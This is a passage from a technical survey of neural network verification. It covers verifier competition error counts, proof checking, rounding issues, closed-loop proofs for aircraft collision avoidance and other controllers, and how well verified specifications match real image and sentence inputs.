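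Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 SAT ReLU instances correctly in 2026. CORA answered 99 correctly and received a penalty on the other. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic tool, received 14 penalties even though it relies on well-tested bound propagation. A possible cause is that a counterexample to a SAT ReLU specification must satisfy very strict conditions, and an attack that moves inputs towards 0 or 1 can stop just short. The published totals do not show whether this happened or whether SuperSimple reported false proofs.

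SoundnessBench, the set with planted counterexamples, has 60 problems on two networks with 1.7 million parameters. SuperSimple's standard attack worked well across most of the competition but found none of these counterexamples.

| Tool | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
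| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Five tools each have exactly 14 accepted proofs, which suggests that 14 specifications are true and the other 46 are false. PyRAT and CORA failed to find most of the counterexamples but, as sound verifiers should, did not report proofs instead. The benchmark comes from the α,β-CROWN team, whose own tool received a penalty on it.

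Both test sets use simple networks with common operations, so a verifier can pass them and still mishandle a transformer. Passing is good evidence only for the parts of the verifier that the tests exercise. Some other benchmarks provide a weaker check. The CIFAR-100 set, for instance, keeps about 18% of problems with known counterexamples to catch tools that wrongly report them as proved.

### What the error counts of 2026 contain

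Ladner and colleagues published one total for each tool, covering both incorrect results and missing counterexamples. Five of the 13 tools had none: Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, Bright and n2v.

| Tool | Count | Benchmarks where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in sentence classification, 294 across 16 others |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in SoundnessBench |
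| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification, 4 in three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in distorted digits, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Most of Agate's very poor total probably did not come from false proofs. David Shriver, who wrote Agate, attributes part of the result to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The results support this explanation. Agate received no credit for counterexamples on any benchmark. It received 661 penalties in sentence classification, where the best tools found 662 false specifications, and 46 on ACAS Xu, against 47 false specifications. Agate seems to have found nearly all of these violations and then recorded them incorrectly.

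An engineer who relies on a proof would care far more about SobolBox's two penalties than about penalties for badly written counterexamples. SobolBox infers a "proof" from sampling, and its results on the image-generation benchmark are consistent with two false proofs, since it received credit for ten counterexamples where other tools found twelve. The published totals weight both kinds of error equally, although a false proof may put a faulty network into use and a badly written counterexample only wastes time.

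The totals also omit false proofs that no other tool refuted, even on problems whose answers the organisers already knew. The organisers say they will explore using those answers in future. ACT's 200 unexplained proofs on vision transformers could include such false proofs, and its ten penalties elsewhere are another reason to check them.

### Borderline counterexamples

Rounding also affects counterexamples, which should be the easiest results to confirm. While preparing the 2025 report, the organisers found inputs that violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore calculated two rankings, one with no tolerance for near misses and one with a small tolerance, as Wu (2025) told the field's mailing list in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. The choice only swapped the tools in fifth and sixth place, which Kaulen and colleagues identify as NNV and nnenum.

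The ranking hardly changed, but the disagreement is hard to resolve in principle. The rules require whoever reports a violation to prove it, and it is unclear whether a counterexample that works on only one machine is enough. If the organisers accept it, they may penalise a verifier whose proof is correct in exact arithmetic, but if they reject it, they penalise a tool for reporting a violation that did occur on its computer.

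For 2026 they settled on a compromise. Besides the exact input check and the single reference program described earlier, the rule lets the output miss the violation conditions by up to 10^−4, but such a near miss cannot overturn another tool's proof. Suppose the specification is y ≤ 3 and a tool submits an input from inside the region:

| Output in the reference run | Result for the counterexample | Result for a rival's proof of y ≤ 3 |
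|---|---|---|
| 3.00005 | Full points | Counted as wrong |
| 2.99995 | Full points | Stands |
| 2.9 | Penalty | Stands |

Two tools can still earn full points for opposite answers, as the middle row shows. The rule at least prevents a sound verifier from losing 150 points because of a rounding error. But the outcome can depend on hardware, because the reference run uses the processor of the machine the team chose, and teams may choose different machines.

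### Proofs that another program can check

Outsiders can check a counterexample, but they have nothing to check when a verifier reports that a property is proved without supplying the proof. In 2022 Omri Isac and three colleagues introduced a way to record proofs from verifiers that combine a linear solver with case splitting. The verifier records its tree of cases and, for each final case, a list of multipliers. A separate checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies the linear constraints in each final case by the recorded multipliers and adds them up. If the resulting constraint cannot be satisfied, that case contains no counterexample.

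In the earlier two-input example, y never exceeds 2, so a proof must rule out y > 2. When both ReLUs are active, y = 2·x1, and multiplying x1 ≤ 1 by 2 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2. When only the ReLU for x1 + x2 is active, y = x1 + x2, and adding x1 ≤ 1 to x2 ≤ 1 gives the same contradiction. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

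Real proofs are much longer because verifiers also derive intermediate facts, called lemmas. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Each lemma needs its own evidence, and the 2022 method stored every lemma the verifier derived, even those the final argument didn't use.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that removes unused lemmas from a verifier's proofs. Once the verifier has ruled out a case, the program looks at which limits the contradiction used, finds the lemmas behind those limits, and repeats the search for each of those lemmas. It then tries to use fewer lemmas at each step. The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the running time of a verifier that already produces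 proofs, so this figure excludes the time needed to produce them.

Duong and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT, have since worked with Matthew Dwyer to publish their own method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require a proof with every claim. Requiring proofs would separate the faults that the 2026 totals combine, because a false proof would fail the check even if no rival verifier had found a counterexample.

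A checked proof still leaves gaps. The checker receives the network as a set of equations, so if the verifier misread the original file, the proof can be valid but apply to the wrong network. A checker that translated the file independently would avoid this problem. Trimming cannot help when a true specification has no short proof. The equations also describe exact arithmetic, so Szász and colleagues' objection applies to checked proofs too.

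### Checking the verifier's rules

Another approach is to prove once that the verifier's rules are correct, instead of checking every result. For example, CROWN's upper bound for a ReLU is a line that meets the graph at both ends of the input range. ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the line between those points. This proof covers every input range and adds nothing to the verifier's running time.

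A soundness proof covers the bounding rule as written in a paper. The code may still implement the rule wrongly, and rounding may push a computed upper bound slightly below the function it should bound. Isac and colleagues consider neural-network verifiers typically too complex to verify in full, which is their main argument for checking proofs instead.

ACT includes a more modest test, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values fall within the bounds ACT has calculated. A value outside its bounds immediately reveals an error, even when the final answer happens to be right. The test can miss errors, and ACT received its ten penalties despite having it.

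### Safer arithmetic

A verifier can protect against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Some incomplete verifiers already do this, and Jia and Rinard consider it more practical for complete ones than exact calculation. They think it can also cover the deployed network if the verifier allows for how that network computes. A later switch to the Winograd method or to lower-precision hardware would require a new analysis, so they ask developers to state which implementations their guarantees apply to. PyRAT restricts its guarantee to CPUs, but this only partly meets their request because it describes where the verifier runs, not where the network does.

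Computing with exact fractions would remove rounding error from the verifier, but it would have slowed Reluplex at least tenfold, and nobody had tested exact mixed-integer solvers on neural networks when Jia and Rinard wrote. The verifier's proofs would also apply only to a network that ran in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.

Verifying a slightly larger radius than the one claimed, such as 0.1 for a claim of 0.09999, is a sensible precaution against accidental rounding errors. It does not guarantee that the claim holds, because an attacker can build a network that magnifies tiny errors into large differences in score.

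The most complete remedy is to change the network so that every weight and activation is a multiple of some fixed step. If the steps are coarse enough, the computer can remove the error entirely by rounding each result to the nearest permitted value. The order of addition then no longer matters, and the verifier and the deployed network compute the same thing. In the extreme case, all weights and activations are −1 or 1, and Jia and Rinard say that verification of such networks is both sound and complete. However, the lack of any proofs for the competition's traffic-sign networks suggests that verifying such networks requires verifiers designed for the purpose.

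## Case studies of networks that steer aircraft and other machines

A network can pass every check on its individual decisions and still steer an aircraft into danger. Property 3 of the 2017 ACAS Xu study forbids "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder approaches from directly ahead. A network could satisfy this property by alternating between "strong left" and "strong right" every second, but an aircraft following that advice would fly almost straight at the intruder. Safety depends on the sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them, so researchers have to verify the network and aircraft together as a closed loop.

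### How a closed-loop proof works

A closed-loop proof starts from a set of states, such as all the positions and speeds at which an encounter could begin. The verifier computes a set containing every command the network could give in those states, then a set containing every state the machine could reach under those commands by the next decision. It repeats the two steps until it has covered a fixed period or the set of states stops changing. If that set never includes an unsafe state, the machine cannot reach one, provided it moves as the model predicts.

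An enclosure usually contains some states that the machine cannot reach, and the next step carries them forward. Suppose a vehicle is at distance x from the centre of its lane, and once a second a small network commands a correction u:

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)
next x = x + u

The correction always equals −0.5x, so the distance halves every second. From any start in [−1, 1], the vehicle is within about 0.001 of the centre after ten seconds. However, the interval method gives u a range of [−0.5, 0.5] and the next x a range of [−1.5, 1.5], because it does not record that a positive x always comes with a negative u. The range for x grows by half every second and reaches about [−58, 58] after ten, so the method fails to prove that the vehicle is safe, even though it is.

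A verifier can avoid this by carrying the formula u = −0.5x forward, which makes the next x exactly 0.5x. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to controllers, similarly combines CROWN's linear bounds with polynomial descriptions of the machine's motion. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also helps. Some error remains at every step for real machines, because they turn and swing, which makes their equations nonlinear.

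### Whole encounters between two aircraft

Julian and Kochenderfer, two of the researchers behind Reluplex, studied the closed-loop problem for collision avoidance in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They built two open-source imitations of the ACAS X family, parts of which were not public. VerticalCAS issues instructions to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS issues instructions to turn. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

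Julian and Kochenderfer divided all possible encounters into small cells and used ReluVal, a bound-propagation verifier, to find which advisories a network could give in each cell. They assumed that any of these advisories could come at any point in the cell, calculated where the aircraft could be one second later, and marked every cell that this region touched. Then they repeated the process from the marked cells. Running ReluVal took 5.5 hours of processor time for the 653,600 cells of VerticalCAS and 227 hours for the 74 million cells of HorizontalCAS.

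The marked cells eventually stopped changing, so the proofs hold for unlimited time. In the basic case, pilots respond immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. The intruder flies level in VerticalCAS. In HorizontalCAS, it flies straight at 185 feet per second, and the protected aircraft flies at 200. Julian and Kochenderfer then relaxed these assumptions.

| System | Assumption | Result |
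|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | Basic case | Proven safe |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot's acceleration off by up to 5 ft/s² | Proven safe |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot's acceleration off by up to 6 ft/s² | No proof |
| VerticalCAS | Pilot up to three seconds late | Proven only after a change to the system |
| HorizontalCAS | Basic case | Proven safe |
| HorizontalCAS | Both aircraft's turn rates off by up to 0.2° per second | Proven only after retraining |
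| HorizontalCAS | Position errors of up to 5% | No proof |
| HorizontalCAS | Intruder as fast as the protected aircraft | No proof |

A proof can fail even when no collision is possible, because the enclosure may reach the danger zone only through states the aircraft could never be in. But the failed proof for pilots who respond late exposed a real weakness. If the intruder is just above, the network advises a descent. A pilot still following an older advisory may climb past the intruder, causing the network to reverse its advice, and this can happen repeatedly. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that blocks a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded. They suggest a similar remedy for HorizontalCAS, where position errors could make the network alternate between advising strong left and strong right turns.

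The basic case is much narrower than the conditions the systems were designed for. The HorizontalCAS design allows for turns of 2° to 4° per second when a pilot is told to make a strong turn, whereas the basic proof assumes exactly 3.5°. Designers could weigh unlikely responses against the nuisance of extra alerts, but a proof must rule out a collision however improbable the responses that lead to it. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) instead calculates probabilities for networks based on VerticalCAS. This avoids treating every response as equally important, but makes the guarantee depend on a statistical model of how aircraft move.

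### Collisions with the original ACAS Xu networks

The 45 networks from the Reluplex study were harder to analyse because they cover wide ranges of speed. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), nobody had yet proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting state. Bak and Tran tried to prove this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), but found collisions.

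The analysis made assumptions that favoured the networks: the sensors were perfect, the drone followed every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. It counted a collision whenever the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally after losing vertical separation.

Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. This left a finite number of inputs, so they could run the network on each one without bounding its layers. They also worked backwards from each possible collision, calculating exactly where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and keeping the states in which the network would have given the command needed to reach the collision. They repeated this step until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart,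 the distance at which the system starts to act.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. They describe four cases:

- A slow drone meets a fast intruder. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone cannot get clear in time.
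- An intruder approaches from behind while the drone is already moving out of its path. The network turns the drone back into the path.
- A drone flying at 964 feet per second collides although the aircraft start 75 seconds away from losing vertical separation.
- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second causes a collision after 159 seconds. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end, when the angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to 180°.

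A longer detection range might prevent the first collision. The second is more worrying, because the drone would have been safe without the system. Developers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by how many near collisions it prevents across many simulations, and a system can do well on that measure while causing a few collisions.

Bak and Tran also simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters. A batch contained about 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only about one batch in 14 contained any when the aircraft were converging in altitude. In the converging case, the fastest drone in a collision flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964 that the backward search found.

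Bak and Tran's method took 32 minutes to prove safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. Airliners cruise more slowly than that, so the proof covers few real drones. It also applies only to the version of the system with rounded inputs, although a manufacturer could build the rounding into the aircraft. Because the method runs the networks themselves, it avoids the numerical errors that affect other verifiers, as long as the aircraft's computer produces the same outputs. The proof has a smaller gap because Bak and Tran checked for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross a circle 1,000 feet wide in less than half a second.

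The 2017 proofs about these networks remain valid, because they concern single decisions. Bak and Tran's result applies to the early prototype, not to the standardised ACAS Xu, which uses lookup tables.

### A lookup table behind the network

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), a team that included Airbus engineers, avoided the closed-loop problem by using the lookup table to define correct behaviour. They divided the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines and tried to prove, for each box, that the table allowed every advisory the network could give there. They first ran the fast verifier DeepPoly, which took about a quarter of an hour, and then ran exact solvers for two to three days on the boxes it had left undecided.

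The boxes without a proof went into a "safety net", a small extract of the original table. In flight, a separate module checks whether the current state lies in one of these boxes. If it does, the table gives the advisory; otherwise, the network does. The network's mistakes therefore don't affect the aircraft, as long as the verifier has identified every box where they might occur.

The demonstration covered 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at the same altitude and each at one fixed speed. Covering the full range of speeds would take about 37 billion boxes. The hybrid is also guaranteed only to behave like the table, so it inherits any fault in the table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses whether the tables themselves are safe.

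In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built open-source versions of the design at the German Aerospace Center. They tested the networks at every grid point of tables based on HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and stored each wrong answer. The networks were right at 99.65% of the horizontal points and 97.77% of the vertical ones. This method does not check the space between grid points, as the boxes of 2021 did, so the system has to round every real encounter to the nearest point.

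Christensen and colleagues emphasise that their systems save memory, taking up 4.76 and 222.83 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes) compared with at least 4,096 MiB for a full ACAS X table. But the tables they compressed were much smaller than the full one. Storing only the best advisory for each grid point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 and 35 MiB without a network. The networks might save more on the real system, whose horizontal tables would have over 20,000 times as many points, but the results from the small version don't establish this. Christensen and colleagues call their results a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of the final size.

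### The closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP, the control researchers' closed-loop competition, does not rank the tools that enter. In 2025, five tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). NNV did not return in 2026, when CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted the same 12. The results below are from *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). The second column gives the number of quantities, such as positions and speeds, that describe the machine at any moment.

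| Benchmark | State variables | Period | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proven by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 5 s or 20 s | Proven for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | Proven by three tools |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proven by three tools, refuted by immrax |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 s or 1 s | Proven for one controller, refuted for the other |
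| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Refuted by three tools |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | Proven by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proven by two tools |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | Proven for both controllers |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | Proven for some climb rates, refuted for others |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 10 s | Proven only for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved |

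The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, making them much smaller than the image classifiers in the open-loop competition. They are hard to verify because they act repeatedly and the proof must also account for the machine's own motion. The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds, and each action can widen the enclosure of possible states. CORA completed the proof only after the range of every starting value was reduced to 40% of its original width.

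Spacecraft docking is hard to verify even though the controller is small and the motion fairly simple. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches its target and depends non-linearly on position. CORA's simulated flights looked stable, but the enclosure it computed grew very rapidly, much as in the lane example. JuliaReach proved the specification when the range of starting speeds was halved.

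The VerticalCAS results are weaker than they appear because the tools considered only one of the several accelerations that the specification allows the pilot at each step. They used either the middle value or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Even the latter may not be the worst case overall, because a different acceleration could lead the network to give worse advice later.

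Training can make proofs easier for closed-loop systems, as it does for image classifiers. The navigation benchmark includes one controller trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the set-trained one. Progress has otherwise been slow. Sasaki and colleagues found that the tools solved almost the same problems as in 2025, and that the main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed.

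### Lyapunov functions and safety certificates

A Lyapunov function can prove a closed-loop property without following the machine step by step. The function V assigns a number to every state. This number is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step until the machine reaches the target. It is like the energy of a ball in a bowl, which friction reduces until the ball rests at the bottom. In the lane example, V = |x| is a Lyapunov function because the distance from the centre halves every second.

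To use a Lyapunov function V, a researcher chooses a limit c and proves that V falls in one step from every state with V ≤ c, except the target itself. A machine that starts in this region cannot leave it, because V would have to rise. The verifier checks only a single step, so its enclosure of the possible states does not grow over many steps. As with the cersyve problems, a researcher can combine all the parts into one network and check it with an open-loop verifier.

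The drone-stability benchmark in the 2026 open-loop competition, on which α,β-CROWN settled every instance, works this way. Some of its answers were counterexamples.

A safety certificate makes a weaker demand. The machine may move about indefinitely, as long as it never reaches an unsafe state. A certificate is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
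- If B is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the next step.

If all three hold, no path can lead from a starting state to an unsafe one. In the lane example, B = |x| − 1 proves that a vehicle starting within 1 unit of the centre always stays within that distance. For complicated machines, researchers often train a network to serve as B. They do not have to trust the training, because a verifier can check the conditions afterwards. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN correctly settled at least 11 of the 12 instances in the cersyve benchmark, which tests such certificates.

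Finding a suitable function is the hard part. A failed check may mean that the controller is unsafe, or only that the proof needs a different V or B.

### When the model is wrong

Three tools in ARCH-COMP proved that the single pendulum's controller works, and immrax refuted this result because it analysed a different version of the controller. The three tools modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, as the benchmark specifies, while immrax modelled a command that changes continuously. Under continuous control, a pendulum starting from one corner of the permitted range misses its target zone at the half-second deadline. An engineer who verified the controller with periodic updates but built the continuous version would therefore have a controller that can fail despite a valid proof.

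The same can happen with the strength of a machine's response. Suppose the vehicle in the lane example responds k times as strongly as its model predicts:

next x = x + k·u = (1 − 0.5k)·x

The proof assumed k = 1 and does not establish which other values of k would be safe. The vehicle returns to the centre for any k between 0 and 4, but at k = 5 it overshoots from x to −1.5x and swings more widely every second.

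Researchers can allow for some error by proving the property for a range of models. In this example, they would prove it for every k from 0.5 to 3 and then measure whether the real vehicle stays in that range. Julian and Kochenderfer did the same with acceleration and turn rates. Wider ranges cover more real behaviour but make the enclosure larger. Their HorizontalCAS proof failed when they loosened the turn rates slightly.

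Bak and Tran's collisions are stronger evidence about the prototype than their safety proof. A proof that assumes perfect sensors and pilots who always follow instructions leaves out much of what goes wrong in flight. But real encounters can come close to these conditions, so a system that causes a collision under them has a fault that needs fixing. Engineers can also replay the collisions in a more detailed simulator.

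Measuring the machine also doesn't establish whether the controller receives the right inputs. The ARCH-COMP controllers all receive numbers such as position and speed, and an engineer can often state a maximum error for these. For a controller that takes camera images as input, a model would also have to describe how the scene, the light and the lens produce the pixels.

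## Whether verified properties describe real conditions

An engineer who wants to verify a network that finds pedestrians in camera images cannot define "an image of a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) points out that writing such a condition is no easier than programming a solution to the task directly. Researchers verify simpler properties instead, so the value of a proof depends on how closely those properties match the conditions the network will meet.

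### Specifying the car instead of the network

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) described early on how hard it is to model an AI system's surroundings. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and a property to prove. The boundary between system and surroundings is clear for a device driver, but for a car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may be unable even to list the variables that matter. Engineers usually compensate by modelling more behaviour than can really occur, but here the verifier would report so many impossible accidents that the results would be useless.

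They proposed to specify the whole car and leave the perception network without a full specification. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give a property of this kind for an emergency braking system:

at all times, if the car is moving, its distance to any obstacle exceeds Δ

Here Δ is the minimum safe distance, and the property is not defined in terms of pixels. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) follows this approach by analysing perception networks in a simulated closed loop with rendered images.

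This makes the property easy to write, but a proof for every traffic scene still has to account for every image a scene can produce and the network's output for each one. Seshia, Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers have to verify large systems part by part, which normally requires a specification for each part. They had derived conditions on a network's inputs from the property of the whole car, but they regard these only as guidance on where to look for counterexamples. The approach therefore seems better suited to finding failures in simulation than to proving that there are none.

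Most verification research still checks the network alone. The inputs a network will encounter form what Cordeiro and colleagues call the data manifold, which they say has no precise mathematical definition in most cases. Researchers commonly substitute a collection of small regions around the training examples.

### What three benchmarks cover

Three benchmarks from the 2026 competition illustrate how much these substitutes leave out.

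| Benchmark | What a proof covers | What a user would want it to cover |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRoom | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm, or rotations of about 0.00025° | The movements of a working robot, in changing light |
| Vision transformers | Changes of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | The same object from other angles and in other light |
| safeNLP | Every point in a box in a 30-dimensional space | Every way of asking the same question |

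MetaRoom's networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object. MetaRoom uses a dense three-dimensional map of measured points to calculate what a camera would see from slightly different positions. For each small movement, the specification gives the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes. Pixels may vary independently between those limits, so the specification also covers many images that no camera position would produce. A larger movement would widen the limits a lot, because a pixel at the edge of an object switches between the object's colour and the background's. This may be why the permitted movements are so small.

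At the sizes that Ladner and colleagues cite, covering one centimetre of travel along one axis would take about 500 specifications, covering one degree of rotation would take 2,000, and covering every combination of the two would take a million. Even then, the proofs would apply only if the room still looked as it did when the researchers mapped it.

A proof for the vision transformers rules out attacks that change each pixel by at most one brightness level, but a passing cloud changes the pixels in a photograph by far more.

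*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found little evidence that robustness to small artificial changes indicates reliability in general. Methods that protected classifiers against artificial changes gave little or no consistent improvement on photographs that differed in natural ways. Only training on larger datasets helped broadly, and the gains were small. The study tested the accuracy of older models, so it is not direct evidence about proofs. But it suggests that users should not treat certified accuracy as a forecast of how a classifier will perform on new photographs.

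### Sentences and their vectors

The safeNLP benchmark concerns chatbots. One of its two networks recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, a question that EU law requires chatbots to answer honestly. The other uses a dataset about harmful advice from medical chatbots. A language model called Sentence-BERT first converts each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers, and the networks classify this vector instead of the text.

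Marco Casadio and three colleagues, who proposed the benchmark, made several versions of each relevant sentence by changing letters and words and by using another language model to rephrase the whole sentence. They then drew the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the versions. The verifier has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

A proof about the box can fail to be a proof about the question. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the box came from two versions of the question (the values here are invented):

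| Sentence or point | Vector | In the box? |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a robot?" | (0.1, 0.6) | Yes, used to draw it |
| "Are you a machine?" | (0.3, 0.2) | Yes, used to draw it |
| "Am I talking to a person?" | (0.4, 0.5) | No |
| "Do you like robots?" | (0.2, 0.4) | Yes |
| No known sentence | (0.3, 0.6) | Yes |

The third sentence has the same meaning as the first two, but the proof does not cover it. The fourth means something different, but the proof covers it and so guarantees that the network will misclassify it. The last point may not correspond to any sentence. Such points are probably very common in the real benchmark, because a 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners and each box is built from a limited number of sentences.

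Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this separation between the objects a user cares about and the vectors a network receives. The gap also affects the many counterexamples that tools found in this benchmark, because each one is a vector, and it is possible that no one will ever type a sentence that produces it.

A developer can estimate the gap by converting new rewordings into vectors and counting how many fall inside the box, then doing the same with sentences that mean something else. This would still be a test rather than a proof. Most of the interpretation of the text happens in Sentence-BERT, which would remain unverified.

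### How much unseen data the regions cover

Geng and colleagues compared every pair of MNIST images showing the same handwritten digit and calculated each pair's largest difference in any pixel. The smallest of these values was well above 0.05, the largest perturbation radius in the 2021 competition. Proofs for the regions around all the training images would therefore cover 0% of the test images.

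Larger regions do not solve this, because they can also contain counterexamples. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 for which a counterexample lies only 0.2 from the nearest training image, closer than the test image is. Part of the problem is how distance is measured. If a pen stroke moves one pixel to the left, some pixels change from black to white, and the distance is close to 1 even though the digits look alike.

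Alternatively, they defined regions by which neurons in the network are active. A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that should be active and others that should be inactive. To find the pattern for the digit 1, they ran the network on the training images of 1s and kept each neuron that was active for at least a share δ of the images, or inactive for at least that share. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match it.

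| δ | Test images of 1s that match (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that if an input matches the pattern for the digit 1, the network labels it a 1. This proof covers 84% of the test images of 1s. The patterns for the other digits match between 71% and 82% of their test images, but the proof without a distance limit is only for the digit 1. Marabou and some simpler checks also showed that no input can match the patterns of two digits at once.

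Covering 84% instead of 0% is a large improvement, but because the pattern comes from the network, the new proof shows only that the network is consistent. A meaningless image that happened to match the pattern would also receive the label 1. Results on CIFAR-10 photographs are weaker. At a radius of 0.12, ten times the usual one, the method succeeded for three of seven images with δ = 0.90, and it ruled out only one wrong label for each. On the digits, the same δ excluded 89% of the 1s.

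*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work and argues that researchers have focused on larger networks and largely overlooked the question of what to specify.

### A runway drawn by a network

The main way to address this problem for camera images is to train a second network, called a generator, to produce them. Katz, Corso and colleagues applied this method to an aircraft taxiing along a runway in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The controller receives an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image from a camera on the wing, estimates the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line, and steers accordingly.

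The generator takes four numbers: the true distance from the centre line, the true heading, and two extra variables that stand for other differences between images, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Its output image goes straight into the controller. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and each has a known range, so closed-loop methods for controllers with numerical inputs work on it.

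The researchers divided the possible states into 16,384 cells, as Julian and Kochenderfer's study of collision avoidance had done. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if it starts out pointing roughly along the runway. They also proved that if it starts within 10 degrees of the right heading, it reaches a small area near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards.

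These guarantees apply only to images the generator can draw. To test the generator, Sydney Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. Even the worst match showed only a slight shift in the line at the runway's edge. The same test exposed a poor alternative generator, which mostly drew the runway between the painted dashes. Such a generator is dangerous because leaving out difficult images makes a proof easier, and nobody can tell from a successful proof that those images are missing.

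The test leaves two gaps. First, even a close match can include small differences, and controllers can react strongly to them. A distance of 1 on the researchers' scale can mean that one pixel changes from white to black, or that all 128 change by about 9% of their range, more than the 8/255 (about 3%) common in robustness studies. The researchers suggest combining the generator with small pixel changes in future work. Second, the training images came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway, so a perfect score would establish only that the generator matches the simulator there. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

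After their first verification results, the researchers also narrowed the range of the generator's extra variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], because the generator often produced flawed images near the ends of the original range. The change was reasonable and hardly affected the match with the training images, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on choices about the generator.

Three years later, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still described this method as the state of the art and noted that there was no established way to model the wide range of real images a system might encounter.

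### Learned fog, blur and slant

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used generators to verify classifiers. Their generator G takes a clean image x and a list of numbers z, and returns a changed version of the image, for example with fog. The specification is:

if the size of z is at most δ, the classifier gives G(x, z) the correct label

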